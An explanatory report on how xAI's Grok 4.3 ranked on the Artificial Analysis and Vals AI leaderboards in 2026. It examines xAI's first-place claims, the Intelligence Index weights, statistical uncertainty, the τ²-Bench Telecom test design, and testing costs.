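# How Grok 4.3 ranked on the Artificial Analysis and Vals AI leaderboards

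## What did xAI say about Grok 4.3, and who runs the two leaderboards?

Grok 4.3 is a large language model from xAI, the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk and 11 researchers founded in 2023. It accepts text and images and produces text. xAI released it to software developers on 30 April 2026 and a few days later advertised its first-place rankings from two companies that test AI models. Artificial Analysis compares models on general ability, price and speed, while Vals AI compares them on professional work such as law and finance.

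The developer's name changed at about the same time. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported. SpaceX absorbed xAI on 6 May as a division named SpaceXAI, according to a copy of Wikipedia's entry on *SpaceXAI*. Sources from mid-2026 onward often use the new name for the same developer.

### The release

In April, xAI offered a beta version to subscribers to SuperGrok, its $30-a-month plan, or Premium+, the social network X's $40 plan, VentureBeat reported in *xAI launches Grok 4.3 at an aggressively low price*. The 30 April release opened the API, which lets developers call the model from their own software. The date comes from *xAI* (2026), a listing by OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models.

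The model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, is 1 million tokens, or very roughly 750,000 English words. A token is a word or a piece of one. xAI's documentation page, *Grok 4.3*, lists a price of $1.25 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. A request with 100,000 tokens of documents and a 2,000-token answer would cost about 13 cents. Prices double above 200,000 input tokens, according to VentureBeat. Grok 4.20, which was the previous model despite its higher-looking number, had cost $2 and $6.

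Grok 4.3 is a reasoning model. It works through a problem in intermediate text before it answers, and customers pay for that text at the output rate, according to The Decoder's *xAI drops Grok 4.3 with steep price cuts*. At launch, OpenRouter told users that they could not turn off or adjust the reasoning. xAI's documentation now lists four levels of reasoning effort: none, low, medium and high. The main published test scores for Grok 4.3 come from the high setting.

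### The claims

xAI announced the model on X on 5 May, in a post that Times of AI reproduced. It wrote that Grok 4.3 "tops the @ArtificialAnlys leaderboards in agentic tool calling and instruction following". Tool calling is the issuing of structured commands to outside software, such as a database or a search engine. It is agentic when the model takes a series of such actions on its own, for instance finding a customer's account and then changing a setting in it. Instruction following is narrower than it sounds, and tests of it check whether an answer obeys explicit constraints on its form or content. The post also put the model first on Vals AI in "enterprise domains like case law and corporate finance".

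Another claim was that Grok 4.3 hallucinates, or presents false statements as fact, less often than its competitors. The Tech Outlook's *Grok 4.3 now live on the xAI API* credited the model with "the lowest hallucination rate on the market", but prefaced this with "it is said" and named no source. Dataconomy's *Grok 4.3 (Non-reasoning)* paraphrased xAI's description more loosely, as "industry-leading non-hallucination". xAI itself published a precise version of the claim on 17 June in *Grok on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), where it also restated the rankings.

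| Subject | Early May 2026 | 17 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic tool calling | Top of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard | First on τ²-Bench Telecom, compared with "major frontier labs" |
| Instruction following | Top of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard | No claim |
| Case law and corporate finance | First on Vals AI | First on Vals AI |
| Hallucination | Lowest rate "on the market" (The Tech Outlook's wording) | First on AA-Omniscience, compared with "major frontier labs" |

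The June wording is much narrower. xAI attached a footnote to both Artificial Analysis claims that limits them to a comparison with "major frontier labs", which it did not list. A smaller developer's model or an older Grok could match or beat Grok 4.3 without making the claims false. On release day, Artificial Analysis' *xAI has launched Grok 4.3* (2026) gave the model 53 on the company's Intelligence Index but reported that the older Grok 4.20 still hallucinated less. The Vals AI claims carried no footnote.

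### Amazon's description

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, began offering the model on 15 June through Bedrock, a service that rents out models from several developers. *Grok 4.3 from xAI now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) calls the model especially well suited to "customer support, web development, case law research, and financial document Q&A". Customer support is the setting of τ²-Bench Telecom, and the law and finance uses match the two Vals AI tests. Only web development has no counterpart among xAI's ranking claims. AWS did not explain how it chose the four uses, but the overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence. The announcement also cited no test, so customers who read it saw the areas where xAI claimed high rankings described simply as the product's strengths.

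AWS's technical page for customers, *Grok 4.3*, lists contract review and credit agreement analysis in place of customer support and web development. It also gives the default reasoning effort on Bedrock as low, so a law firm that keeps the default is not running the model at the setting used for the main published scores.

Eric Jiang, who leads xAI's API and enterprise post-training teams, then wrote a longer blog post with four AWS employees. Their post, *Introducing Grok on Amazon Bedrock*, repeated the first-place rankings and attributed them to xAI, but wrongly introduced them as results on xAI's "own benchmarks". Outside companies ran these tests, so the mistake makes the evidence seem weaker than it is.

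### Artificial Analysis

Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron founded Artificial Analysis. Both came from strategy consulting, Hill-Smith from McKinsey. According to the notes on Podverse for an interview about the company, it began in 2023 as a side project while Hill-Smith was building a legal AI assistant, and the public site opened in January 2024.

Artificial Analysis runs its own tests because developers' figures are hard to compare. The Podverse notes give the example of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on a well-known knowledge test with the help of 32 worked examples in the prompt. Artificial Analysis gives every model the same prompts. Under what it calls a mystery shopper policy, its staff also register accounts without the company's domain and run tests through them, so that a developer cannot give the testers a better model than its customers get.

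Less of the protection comes from keeping the questions secret. τ²-Bench Telecom and IFBench, the tests behind the tool-calling and instruction-following claims, are research benchmarks whose tasks anyone can download. A developer could train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the mystery shopper policy doesn't protect against that.

Artificial Analysis earns its money from subscriptions and private work. *Access the world's leading insights on AI* lists its Pro plan at $417 a month per seat, with negotiated prices for large organisations. The company also sells custom benchmarking and invites AI developers to enquire about private benchmarking and "launch support". One of the founders told the podcast Latent Space that "No one pays to be on the website," but a company on the public ranking can also be a client, which gives Artificial Analysis a commercial interest in good relations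 with developers. The release-day post on Grok 4.3 reported the worse hallucination figure alongside the gains, which is some evidence that this interest does not dictate the results.

Artificial Analysis's investors are mostly well-known people in the industry. A job listing on Standout gives the total raised as $3.5 million and names Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross, Andrew Ng, Adam D'Angelo and Clem Delangue. It associates Friedman with Meta and D'Angelo with OpenAI, which both compete with xAI on the ranking. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, calls the firm an "independent AI testing authority" and discloses in parentheses that Ng has invested in it, without giving the amount.

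### Vals AI

Rayan Krishnan and Langston Nashold, who both studied computer science at Stanford, founded Vals AI. The company says on its website that it runs all of its own evaluations and creates many of its benchmarks in-house. Specialists in a field help turn real tasks into test questions, and software grades the answers.

The fullest account of Vals AI's methods comes from an interested party, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *Investing in Vals* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) says that Vals AI keeps its private test sets hidden and limits the number of runs on them. Both measures make it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers. But to test a model available only through an API, Vals AI has to send its questions to a server that the developer or a partner controls, and limiting runs reduces that exposure without ending it. Some tests on the site also use public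 questions. LegalBench, for example, is a public academic collection.

Vals AI's customer revenue is harder to trace than Artificial Analysis's. Its documented funding consists of venture capital and outside support for particular benchmarks. On 13 August 2026, the company announced a $40 million round, led by Andreessen Horowitz, that valued it at $400 million. According to WSGR, the law firm that advised Vals AI on the round, Hudson River Trading and NextLadder Ventures joined as new investors, while Bloomberg, 8VC and Pear VC had already invested in the company before. NextLadder has also supported Vals AI's financial coaching benchmark.

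Andreessen Horowitz has also invested in xAI, which named the firm among the investors in its $6 billion funding round of May 2024. It is unclear whether the firm still had a stake when it backed Vals AI. SpaceX had bought xAI by then, on terms that Fortune described as undisclosed, and any remaining stake would probably have become one in SpaceX. xAI advertised Grok 4.3's first places in May, three months before Andreessen Horowitz led the Vals AI round, and WSGR does not list the firm among Vals AI's earlier investors. Any conflict of interest would therefore affect later rankings.

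### How a test becomes a ranking

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. CritPt, for example, has 71 unpublished doctoral-level physics problems, and a model's score is the percentage it solves.

Physics problems with definite answers are easy to mark, but for essays, spreadsheets or legal memos, testers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's work. In GDPval-AA, a test of office tasks, Artificial Analysis gave the same assignment to two models and had Google's Gemini 3 Pro decide which had done better. The choice of judge and marking rules can change the results. Vals AI recently regraded applications that 51 models had already built for its Vibe Code Bench, using a newer testing agent, a second judge and a stricter pass mark. Scores fell, and models in the middle of the table changed places.

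A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too closely for it to separate them. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, GPT-5.2 scored 96.88% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview 96.68%, and Artificial Analysis dropped the test from its index. Li and colleagues report that in May 2026 Vals AI also replaced CorpFin, its corporate finance test, with a new one on Excel modelling because CorpFin no longer differentiated enough between models. xAI was still advertising its first place on CorpFin in mid-June.

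Even on an unsaturated benchmark, part of any lead may be luck in the choice of questions. The standard error measures how much a score might change with a different sample of similar questions. If each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. A model that gets 80% on 500 questions has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, and halving that would take 2,000 questions.

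Vals AI's results page, *Grok 4.3*, lists a LegalBench score of 84.46% with a margin of 0.42 points. If that margin is a standard error, about two in three fresh samples would put the score between 84.0% and 84.9%. If a second model has the same standard error and the errors are independent, the standard error of the gap between the two scores is √(0.42² + 0.42²), or about 0.6 points, so a lead of less than about 1.2 points could easily be chance. Models on a leaderboard usually answer the same questions, which cancels out some of the luck, so a somewhat smaller lead can be real.

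## What does a score of 53 on the Intelligence Index mean?

Grok 4.3's score of 53 is a weighted average of its results on ten tests, on a scale from 0 to 100. It placed the model seven points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the leader at the time, and four points ahead of Grok 4.20. The score is not the percentage of questions Grok 4.3 answered correctly. The model got 98% on simulated customer support and 35% on a set of expert-level questions, and one of the ten tests isn't scored as a percentage of correct answers.

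The score also applies only to version 4.0 of the Index, which Artificial Analysis used from January to June 2026 and deliberately made harder than the previous version. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports that the best models scored 50 or below at its launch, compared with 73 on the previous version. Grok 4.3 would therefore have led the Index in January, but at the end of April its score put it eighth on Artificial Analysis's published chart.

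### The ten tests and their weights

Version 4.0 had four categories, each worth a quarter of the score, according to the version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. *LLM Benchmark Results*, a site that combines several rankings, lists the tests in each category.

| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | GDPval-AA | Produce documents, slides and spreadsheets for office tasks | 16.7% |
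| Agents | τ²-Bench Telecom | Solve a simulated phone customer's technical problem | 8.3% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench Hard | Complete difficult jobs by typing commands to a computer | 16.7% |
| Coding | SciCode | Write code for scientific problems | 8.3% |
| Scientific reasoning | Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert-level questions from many disciplines | 12.5% |
| Scientific reasoning | GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry | 6.25% |
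| Scientific reasoning | CritPt | Solve unpublished doctoral-level physics problems | 6.25% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Recall facts, and decline to answer when unsure | 12.5% |
| General | AA-LCR | Reason over long documents | 6.25% |
| General | IFBench | Obey explicit constraints on an answer | 6.25% |

The category weights come from Artificial Analysis. The weights of the individual tests are reconstructed, because the company's methodology page now lists them only for the current version, 5.0.

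Artificial Analysis also publishes a separate Coding Index, built from the same two tests, and Grok 4.20's scores suggest that it gives Terminal-Bench Hard twice the weight of SciCode. LLMBase's *Grok 4.20 0309 v2 (Reasoning)*, which republishes Artificial Analysis's data, gives the model 37.9% on Terminal-Bench Hard, 45.6% on SciCode and 40.5 on the Coding Index. A plain average of the two results would be 41.8, while counting Terminal-Bench Hard twice gives (2 × 37.9 + 45.6)/3, which is 40.5.

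In the agents category, GDPval-AA reports an Elo rating, a number computed from head-to-head comparisons. Artificial Analysis converts this rating to a percentage so it can average it with other percentages. Its chart of the test is labeled with the rule (Elo − 500)/2000, which *WorkGenesis* (2026), a research paper on training AI agents for office work, calls the official formula. A rating of 500 becomes 0%, 2,500 becomes 100%, and Grok 4.3's 1,500 becomes 50%.

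Both sources describe the June version of GDPval-AA, but the rule also fits the April figures. Grok 4.20 without reasoning had a rating of 1043, which converts to 27.2%. Design for Online's *xAI: Grok 4.20*, in its copy of Artificial Analysis's data, lists the model at 59.9% on τ²-Bench Telecom and 38.3 on the Agentic Index. Counting GDPval-AA twice gives an index of 38.1, while equal weights would give 43.5, which is much too high.

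The best guide to the weights of the six remaining tests is the next version of the Index, whose weights Artificial Analysis (2026) published in June. In that version, Humanity's Last Exam counts twice as much as GPQA Diamond or CritPt, and AA-Omniscience counts twice as much as AA-LCR. The table applies the same ratios to version 4.0. IFBench was no longer in the Index by June, so its 6.25% assumes that it counted as much as AA-LCR.

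With these weights, GDPval-AA and Terminal-Bench Hard make up a third of the score. To gain one Index point, a model must improve by 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench Hard or 120 Elo on GDPval-AA, compared with 12 percentage points on τ²-Bench Telecom or 16 on IFBench. xAI bases its tool-calling and instruction-following claims on the last two tests, but a model can come first on both without raising its Index score much.

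The average also combines tests on which the best models score close to the maximum with tests on which they still score very low. A perfect result on τ²-Bench Telecom would add only another 0.2 Index points to Grok 4.3's score. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reported that the best CritPt score when version 4.0 of the Index launched was GPT-5.2's 11.6%, and that several models solved nothing. Grok 4.3 could not have been expected to score near 100, so 53 is a stronger result than half marks would suggest.

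Nearly everything in the suite is English text. Artificial Analysis tests image input, speech and other languages separately, so the score of 53 has little bearing on how well Grok 4.3 reads a scanned form or answers a customer in Portuguese.

### Grok 4.3 and its rivals

MEO Advisors republished the scores to one decimal place on 7 June. GPT-5.5 had 60.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had 57.3, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 57.2 and Grok 4.3 had 53.2. Meta's Muse Spark and Anthropic's cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored just below Grok 4.3.

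Models with similar totals can be good at quite different things. The day before the Grok 4.3 release, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 1314, well under the 1500 that Grok 4.3 then achieved. That difference gave Grok 4.3 an advantage of about 1.6 Index points. Since Gemini still finished 4 points ahead overall, it must have led by about 5.6 points on the other nine tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated 1676, was about 1.5 Index points ahead of Grok 4.3 on GDPval-AA's office tasks but finished slightly behind it overall.

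The Index puts these three models in the wrong order for making spreadsheets and slide decks, so a buyer who wants those would do better to look at the GDPval-AA ratings.

GDPval-AA accounted for about half of Grok 4.3's deficit against Claude Opus 4.7 (2.1 of 4.1 points) and a third of its deficit against GPT-5.5 (2.3 of 7 points). xAI had greatly narrowed the gap on office tasks, but they still contributed more to Grok 4.3's deficit against the two leaders than any other single test could easily have done, given how the index weights its tests.

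xAI went from 9 points behind the lead in March 2026 to 7 behind at the end of April, even though OpenAI had released a stronger model in between. In March, Grok 4.20 Beta scored 48, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 shared the lead at 57, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*. Grok 4 had scored 6 points less than Grok 4.20 Beta.

Grok 4.3 soon lost that position. LMLearning's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), a Chinese copy of the ranking dated 31 May, lists at least ten entries above Grok 4.3, led by Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.8 with 61. The copy counts each reasoning setting as a separate entry, so three of those entries are GPT-5.5, but newcomers such as Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max (57) and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash (55) had also passed Grok 4.3.

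Settings matter at least as much for Grok 4.3 itself. It scored 31 with reasoning switched off instead of set to high, according to Dataconomy, which reproduced Artificial Analysis data from 8 May. That score was above the median of 24 for comparable models without reasoning, but it ranked 154th of 521 entries overall. Dataconomy's copy contains at least one error, an impossible 658% for GPQA Diamond, though its Coding Index of 25.1 follows from the two coding scores beside it.

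Turning reasoning off lowered scores most where the model had to keep track of a lot of material. Its score on AA-LCR, the long-document test, fell from 64.3% to 24.7%. On Terminal-Bench Hard, its score halved from 37.9% to 18.9%. Artificial Analysis found that the model took about 15 seconds to start answering at high reasoning effort and under one second without reasoning. A company that turns reasoning off to make a chatbot respond faster gets a model that scores 22 points lower on the Index than the one xAI advertised.

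### Where the four points came from

Multiplying each test's change in score by its weight shows how much that test contributed to Grok 4.3's gain over Grok 4.20. The Grok 4.20 scores are for its latest version, 0309 v2, dated 7 April. Most of the Grok 4.3 scores come from LLMBase's listing for *Grok 4.3 (high)*.

| Test | Grok 4.20 | Grok 4.3 | Effect on the Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | 1179 Elo (34.0%) | 1500 Elo (50.0%) | +2.68 |
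| τ²-Bench Telecom | 93.0% | 97.7% | +0.39 |
| AA-LCR | 58.0% | 64.3% | +0.39 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 32.2% | 35.0% | +0.35 |
| SciCode | 45.6% | 47.3% | +0.14 |
| IFBench | 81.2% | 81.3% | +0.01 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 37.9% | 37.9% | 0 |
| AA-Omniscience | – | Accuracy 8 points higher, non-hallucination rate 8 points lower | About 0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.1% | 90.1% | −0.06 |

These effects add up to 3.90 points, which matches the actual gain of 3.9, from 49.3 to 53.2. CritPt is missing from the table, but the match leaves almost no room for a change in its score. The match also suggests that the reconstructed weights are right or nearly right. The zero for AA-Omniscience assumes that version 4.0 weighted accuracy and the avoidance of false answers equally, in which case Grok 4.3's gain on one cancelled its loss on the other.

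GDPval-AA, which tests office work, supplied nearly 70% of the improvement. xAI's announcement did not mention office work. It cited the leaderboards for τ²-Bench Telecom and IFBench, which together supplied a tenth of the improvement, almost all of it from τ²-Bench Telecom. Readers of the announcement could easily have assumed that those two benchmarks explained most of the Index's rise.

The jump on GDPval-AA is too big to be noise. Grok 4.20's rating had an error range of about 25 points either way, and models rated near 1500 had similar ranges. Combined, these give the 321-point gain an uncertainty of about 35 points, equivalent to 0.3 Index points on a gain of 2.7. But a language model judges this test by comparing pairs of finished work, so most of the rise from 49 to 53 depends on that model's judgments, whereas a SciCode result depends on whether the code runs correctly.

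xAI had begun to improve on this test before Grok 4.3. The first version of Grok 4.20, from March, had a rating of 1045, and the April revision added 134 points. By the same conversion that is worth 1.1 Index points, enough to account for the small step from 48 to 49.

The two Grok models had nearly the same coding scores. Both scored 37.9% on Terminal-Bench Hard, which has 44 tasks, such as modernising an old COBOL program and recovering a lost password. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times, so that score corresponds to 50 successes in 132 attempts. Coding makes up a quarter of the Index but contributed only 0.14 points to the four-point gain, so the overall improvement would have been almost irrelevant to a software team choosing between the two models.

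### What a gap of one or two points can show

Artificial Analysis has estimated the Index's 95% confidence interval at less than ±1%, based on running the tests more than ten times on certain models. If ±1% means one point on the 0–100 scale, repeating the whole suite would rarely change a model's score by more than a point. The gap between two such scores has an uncertainty of up to about 1.4 points.

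Grok 4.3's 3.9-point gain over its predecessor is well outside that range, and so is the 4-point gap between it and both Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Its lead over Muse Spark and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is not clearly outside the range. Rounding makes close scores even harder to read, since the chart shows 53.4 as 53 and 53.6 as 54. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview are 0.1 points apart, so they are effectively tied.

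Repeating the same questions shows only how much a model's answers vary between runs. The score also depends on which questions happen to be in the test. This effect was considerable in version 4.0, mainly because Terminal-Bench Hard had only 44 tasks but counted for one-sixth of the Index. If those tasks are treated as a sample of many similar ones, Grok 4.3's score of 37.9% has a standard error of between 4.2 and 7.3 percentage points. The lower figure applies if all tasks are equally hard for the model, and the higher one if it always passes some and always fails the rest. Divided by six, that is 0.7 to 1.2 Index points from this one test.

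A model that reliably solves three more of those 44 tasks gains 1.1 points on the Index. Every model gets the same tasks, but one developer's model may still score higher because a particular task happens to suit it. A one-point gap is therefore no reason to prefer a model, and a two-point gap is weak evidence unless it also appears on the tests closest to the work the model will do.

### What the test run cost

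Artificial Analysis also reports the cost of running each model through the whole suite, calculated from the number of tokens used and the developer's prices. Grok 4.3 cost $395, compared with $3,959 for GPT-5.5 and $4,811 for Claude Opus 4.7. Grok's low prices explain part of the difference. Artificial Analysis also found that Grok 4.3 used fewer tokens than other leading models, about as many as MiniMax M2.7, a Chinese model.

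On release day the company described Grok 4.3 as "sitting comfortably on the Pareto frontier for intelligence versus cost". A model is on this frontier if no other model scores at least as high for less money. Of the three models above, Grok 4.3 is on the frontier because it cost the least, and GPT-5.5 is on it because it scored the highest. Claude Opus 4.7 is not, because GPT-5.5 scored three points more and cost $852 less.

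Being on the frontier is a fairly modest distinction, because the cheapest model on any chart is always on it, however badly it scores, unless another model costs the same and scores better. The frontier also doesn't help a buyer choose between two models that are both on it. GPT-5.5 scored 7 points higher than Grok 4.3 and cost about $3,560 more. The more expensive model could be the better buy for a bank checking loan agreements, where one missed clause can cost more than that, but probably not for a shop sorting customer emails.

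Cost per point, about $7 for Grok 4.3 and $66 for GPT-5.5, makes the choice look easier than it is. A model that scored only 20 but cost $20 would beat both, at $1 per point.

The bill was about 20% lower than Grok 4.20's, which was roughly $490. Grok 4.3 used about 44% more output tokens, but each one cost 58.3% less, so spending on output fell to about 60% of its earlier level (1.44 × 0.417). Input tokens were 37.5% cheaper. If Grok 4.3 had used the same number of input tokens as Grok 4.20, spending on input would have fallen to 62.5% of its earlier level, and the total bill would have fallen by nearly 40% instead of 20%.

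So Grok 4.3 must have used more input as well. Even if input had made up Grok 4.20's entire bill, input use would have had to rise by 28% to produce the reported total, or by 60% if input had made up half the bill. The most likely cause is the agentic tests. At each step, a model usually receives the whole history of the task again as input, so input grows quickly when a model works for longer. xAI's double rate for requests above 200,000 input tokens may also have added to the total.

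The April figures left out the discount that developers often give on input a model has just processed. This discount would apply to much of that repeated history, but Artificial Analysis began to include it only with version 4.1 in June. The April figures, including the $395, could therefore overstate what customers paid for long agentic tasks on Grok 4.3 and its rivals.

The saving over Grok 4.20 came entirely from xAI's price cut. At Grok 4.3's prices, running the suite on the older model would have cost about $310 or less, because it used fewer tokens of both kinds. Design for Online has since listed Grok 4.20 at $1.25 per million input tokens, the same as Grok 4.3, which removes at least part of the newer model's cost advantage.

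## Did Grok 4.3 lead in agentic tool calling?

Grok 4.3 scored 98% on τ²-Bench Telecom, the agentic tool calling test behind xAI's claim, but it did not have sole first place. Several Chinese models scored about the same on the test, which simulates technical support for phone customers. Grok 4.3 trailed on broader tests of agentic work. It was far behind GPT-5.5 on GDPval-AA, which tests office work, and in a simulated vending machine business it let days go by without doing anything.

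### How τ²-Bench Telecom works

Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) designed *τ²-Bench* to fill a gap in earlier tests of customer service agents. Four of the five authors work at Sierra, a company that sells such agents. In the older τ-bench, which covers a shop and an airline, only the agent can change anything, and the simulated customer just supplies information. In a real support call, the customer often has to restart the phone or change a setting. τ²-Bench therefore gives the simulated customer tools as well, which Barres and colleagues call dual control.

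The model under test plays the agent and has 13 tools, seven for reading the phone company's records and six for changing them. A second language model plays the customer and has 30 tools for a simulated phone, half for reading its state and half for changing it. Neither can use the other's tools. If a customer abroad has no data, for instance, the agent may have to enable roaming on the account before the phone can connect.

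Formally, this is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of several parties acting in a shared world that none of them can see in full. The state consists of the company's database, the phone's settings and the conversation history. On each turn, one party either uses a tool or sends a message, and it sees only the results of its own tools and the messages it receives. A reward function scores the state from 0 to 1, but in practice a task is either solved or not solved.

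Barres and colleagues built the tasks from 15 groups of small faults. Each fault comes with one piece of code that causes it, one that repairs it and one that checks the repair. A program combines faults, taking at most one from each group, and confirms that the phone works only after the last repair. This produced 2,285 tasks, and the researchers selected 114 for the test. The customer has no service in 29 tasks, mobile data doesn't work in 36, and picture messages fail in 49. The no-service tasks take 2.3 actions to repair on average and the picture-message tasks take six, with a maximum of 12.

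The agent also receives a written policy with procedures for diagnosing each kind of problem, so it doesn't have to know in advance how phones fail. It must choose the right procedure, follow it in order and keep track of what the customer has already tried.

One of the two customer personas is a patient 41-year-old office administrator who gives detailed feedback. The other, who is harder to help, is a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technical terms confusing and worries that restarting the phone will delete photos. A third group of tasks has no persona, and models from 2025 did about as badly on those as with the librarian, or worse.

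### One task from start to finish

In the example that Barres and colleagues print in full, a customer named John Smith has no service. Before the conversation starts, the program switches his simulated phone to airplane mode and unseats the SIM card. The model playing Smith isn't given this information. Its instructions are to report the problem, show mild frustration if the first suggestion fails, and consider the problem fixed only when the status bar shows a signal.

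The agent asks Smith to identify himself and finds his account by phone number. It then asks whether airplane mode is on. Smith checks with one of his tools, which reports that airplane mode is on and that the SIM card is invalid, but he tells the agent only about airplane mode. The agent tells him to turn it off. He does, but there is still no signal.

The agent has to look beyond the first fault to solve the problem. It asks about the SIM card, learns that the phone doesn't recognise it, and tells Smith to take the card out and put it back in. The phone then shows full signal strength, and Smith ends the conversation.

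The program now checks only whether the phone's service status is "connected". It is, so the agent passes. A partial repair earns no credit. Telecom tasks also aren't graded on manner or efficiency, so an agent that had asked Smith to restart his phone five times would pass too, as long as the service came back. The advantage of such a simple check is that no language model has to judge the result.

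### Eight failures in 342 attempts

The test was hard when it was new. Barres and colleagues reported success rates of 34% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 42% for its o4-mini and 49% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini scored 18 and 25 percentage points higher when they controlled the phone themselves, so guiding another party accounted for much of the difficulty. Their success rate was close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions.

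Less than a year later, Grok 4.3 scored 98%, which Artificial Analysis described as 5 points above Grok 4.20 and "in line with GLM-5.1", a model from the Chinese developer Z AI. The more exact figure is 97.7%, which can't come from one or two runs of the 114 tasks. It could come from three runs, with 334 successes in 342 attempts, or from five. Three is more likely, because Artificial Analysis also ran Terminal-Bench Hard three times. In that case, Grok 4.3 failed eight times in all, an average of about 2.7 per run.

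The same calculation works for the other scores. On 13 May, *AI Benchmark Digest*, a newsletter that tracks changes on many leaderboards, reported that China Mobile's JT-35B-Flash had taken first place among 405 entries on Artificial Analysis's list, displacing Z AI's GLM-4.7-Flash, which dates from January (Doroshenko, 2026). The figures for GLM-5 and for Grok 4.20 before its April revision come from a March article by Aigazine, a less reliable source.

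| Model | Score | Failures in 342 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| JT-35B-Flash | 99.1% | 3 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 98.8% | 4 |
| GLM-5 | 98.2% | 6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 97.7% | 8 |
| Grok 4.20 (March) | 96.5% | 12 |
| Grok 4.20 (April revision) | 93.0% | 24 |

Grok 4.3 failed five more conversations than the first-placed model, JT-35B-Flash, a gap of 1.5 percentage points. If every attempt is independent, Grok 4.3's score has a standard error of 0.8 points. If it always passes some tasks and always fails the others, so that repeats add no information, the standard error is 1.4 points. The uncertainty of the gap is larger than that of either score alone, so these models are effectively tied.

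Grok 4.3 failed eight attempts. For chance to be an unlikely explanation for a lead over every rival, each rival would have had to fail about 20 times, which is a score of 94%. Several scored well above that. A test with 114 tasks can show that a model belongs to the leading group, but it can't rank the models within that group when each fails only a handful of attempts.

The simulated customer may have caused some of Grok 4.3's eight failures. When Barres and colleagues had people check 50 telecom conversations, they found that the simulated customer had made mistakes in eight of them (16%). In three (6%), the mistake made the task impossible to complete. At that rate even a flawless agent would score only about 94%, so the simulated customer must have made such mistakes less often in Artificial Analysis's runs than in that small sample. But if it spoiled just one attempt in a hundred, that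 would account for three or four of Grok 4.3's failures, which is enough to change the order at the top of the table.

The 5-point gain over Grok 4.20 is more reliable, since it amounts to 16 fewer failures. But Artificial Analysis measured it against the April revision, which scored lower than the March version. If Aigazine's figure for March is right, Grok 4.3 beat the March version by just over one point. Most of the gain would then be a recovery of points the April revision had lost, through either a real decline or an unlucky set of runs.

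### Whether xAI's claim was true

xAI said on 5 May that Grok 4.3 "tops" the leaderboard. It had some basis for this in Artificial Analysis's own post, which referred to "leading scores" on τ²-Bench Telecom and on IFBench. But on the full list GLM-4.7-Flash was almost certainly ahead already, because it was the model that JT-35B-Flash displaced eight days later. Artificial Analysis's charts usually show a selection of models. That would explain why Aigazine had GLM-5 in first place in March and Grok 4.20 in second, with no mention of GLM-4.7-Flash.

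xAI's narrower claim from June, first place among "major frontier labs", is easier to defend. In March, Grok 4.20 was already ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Aigazine. Whether the claim holds depends mostly on Z AI. If it counts as a major frontier lab, GLM-5 had the higher score and Grok 4.3 was at best tied for first.

Grok 4.3 now trails JT-35B-Flash and Z AI's newer GLM-5.2, which lead Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* with 99.1% each, followed by GLM-4.7-Flash. Artificial Analysis dropped the test from its Intelligence Index in June.

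A model can score 99% on τ²-Bench Telecom without being strong in general. JT-35B-Flash ranked first of 405 on the test but 141st of 799 in the overall rating that Doroshenko computes from many benchmarks. One possible explanation is training aimed at this kind of task. A developer could do this without using the test questions, by training a model on the 2,171 tasks that Barres and colleagues left out, which draw on the same set of faults. There is no evidence that xAI or China Mobile did this, and a high score can also come from ordinary training on customer service conversations.

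### GDPval-AA: office work

GDPval-AA, the source of most of Grok 4.3's gain on the Intelligence Index, is a much broader test of agentic work. OpenAI developed the underlying tasks with professionals who averaged 14 years of experience. The 220 tasks it published cover 44 occupations in nine industries, including finance, health care and law.

Artificial Analysis gives each model web access and a shell, a program for running commands and code. The model decides what to look up, what to calculate and when to stop. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes how a later version of the test is scored. A judge compares two models' files with the models' names hidden, and the company then calculates the Elo ratings that best fit all the results. The later version draws its judges from a panel of three language models, while the April version used only Gemini 3 Pro.

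Even after its 321-point gain, Grok 4.3's rating of 1500 was 276 points below GPT-5.5's, and Artificial Analysis expected it to win about 17% of comparisons between the two. Under the standard Elo formula, the lower-rated model's expected share of wins is 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)), where d is the difference between the ratings. When d is 276, this is 1/(1 + 4.9), or 17%. At that rate, Grok 4.3 would produce the better work on about 37 of the 220 tasks, counting a tie as half a win.

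| Opponent | Rating | Expected win rate for Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1776 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1753 | 19% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1535 | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1314 | 74% |
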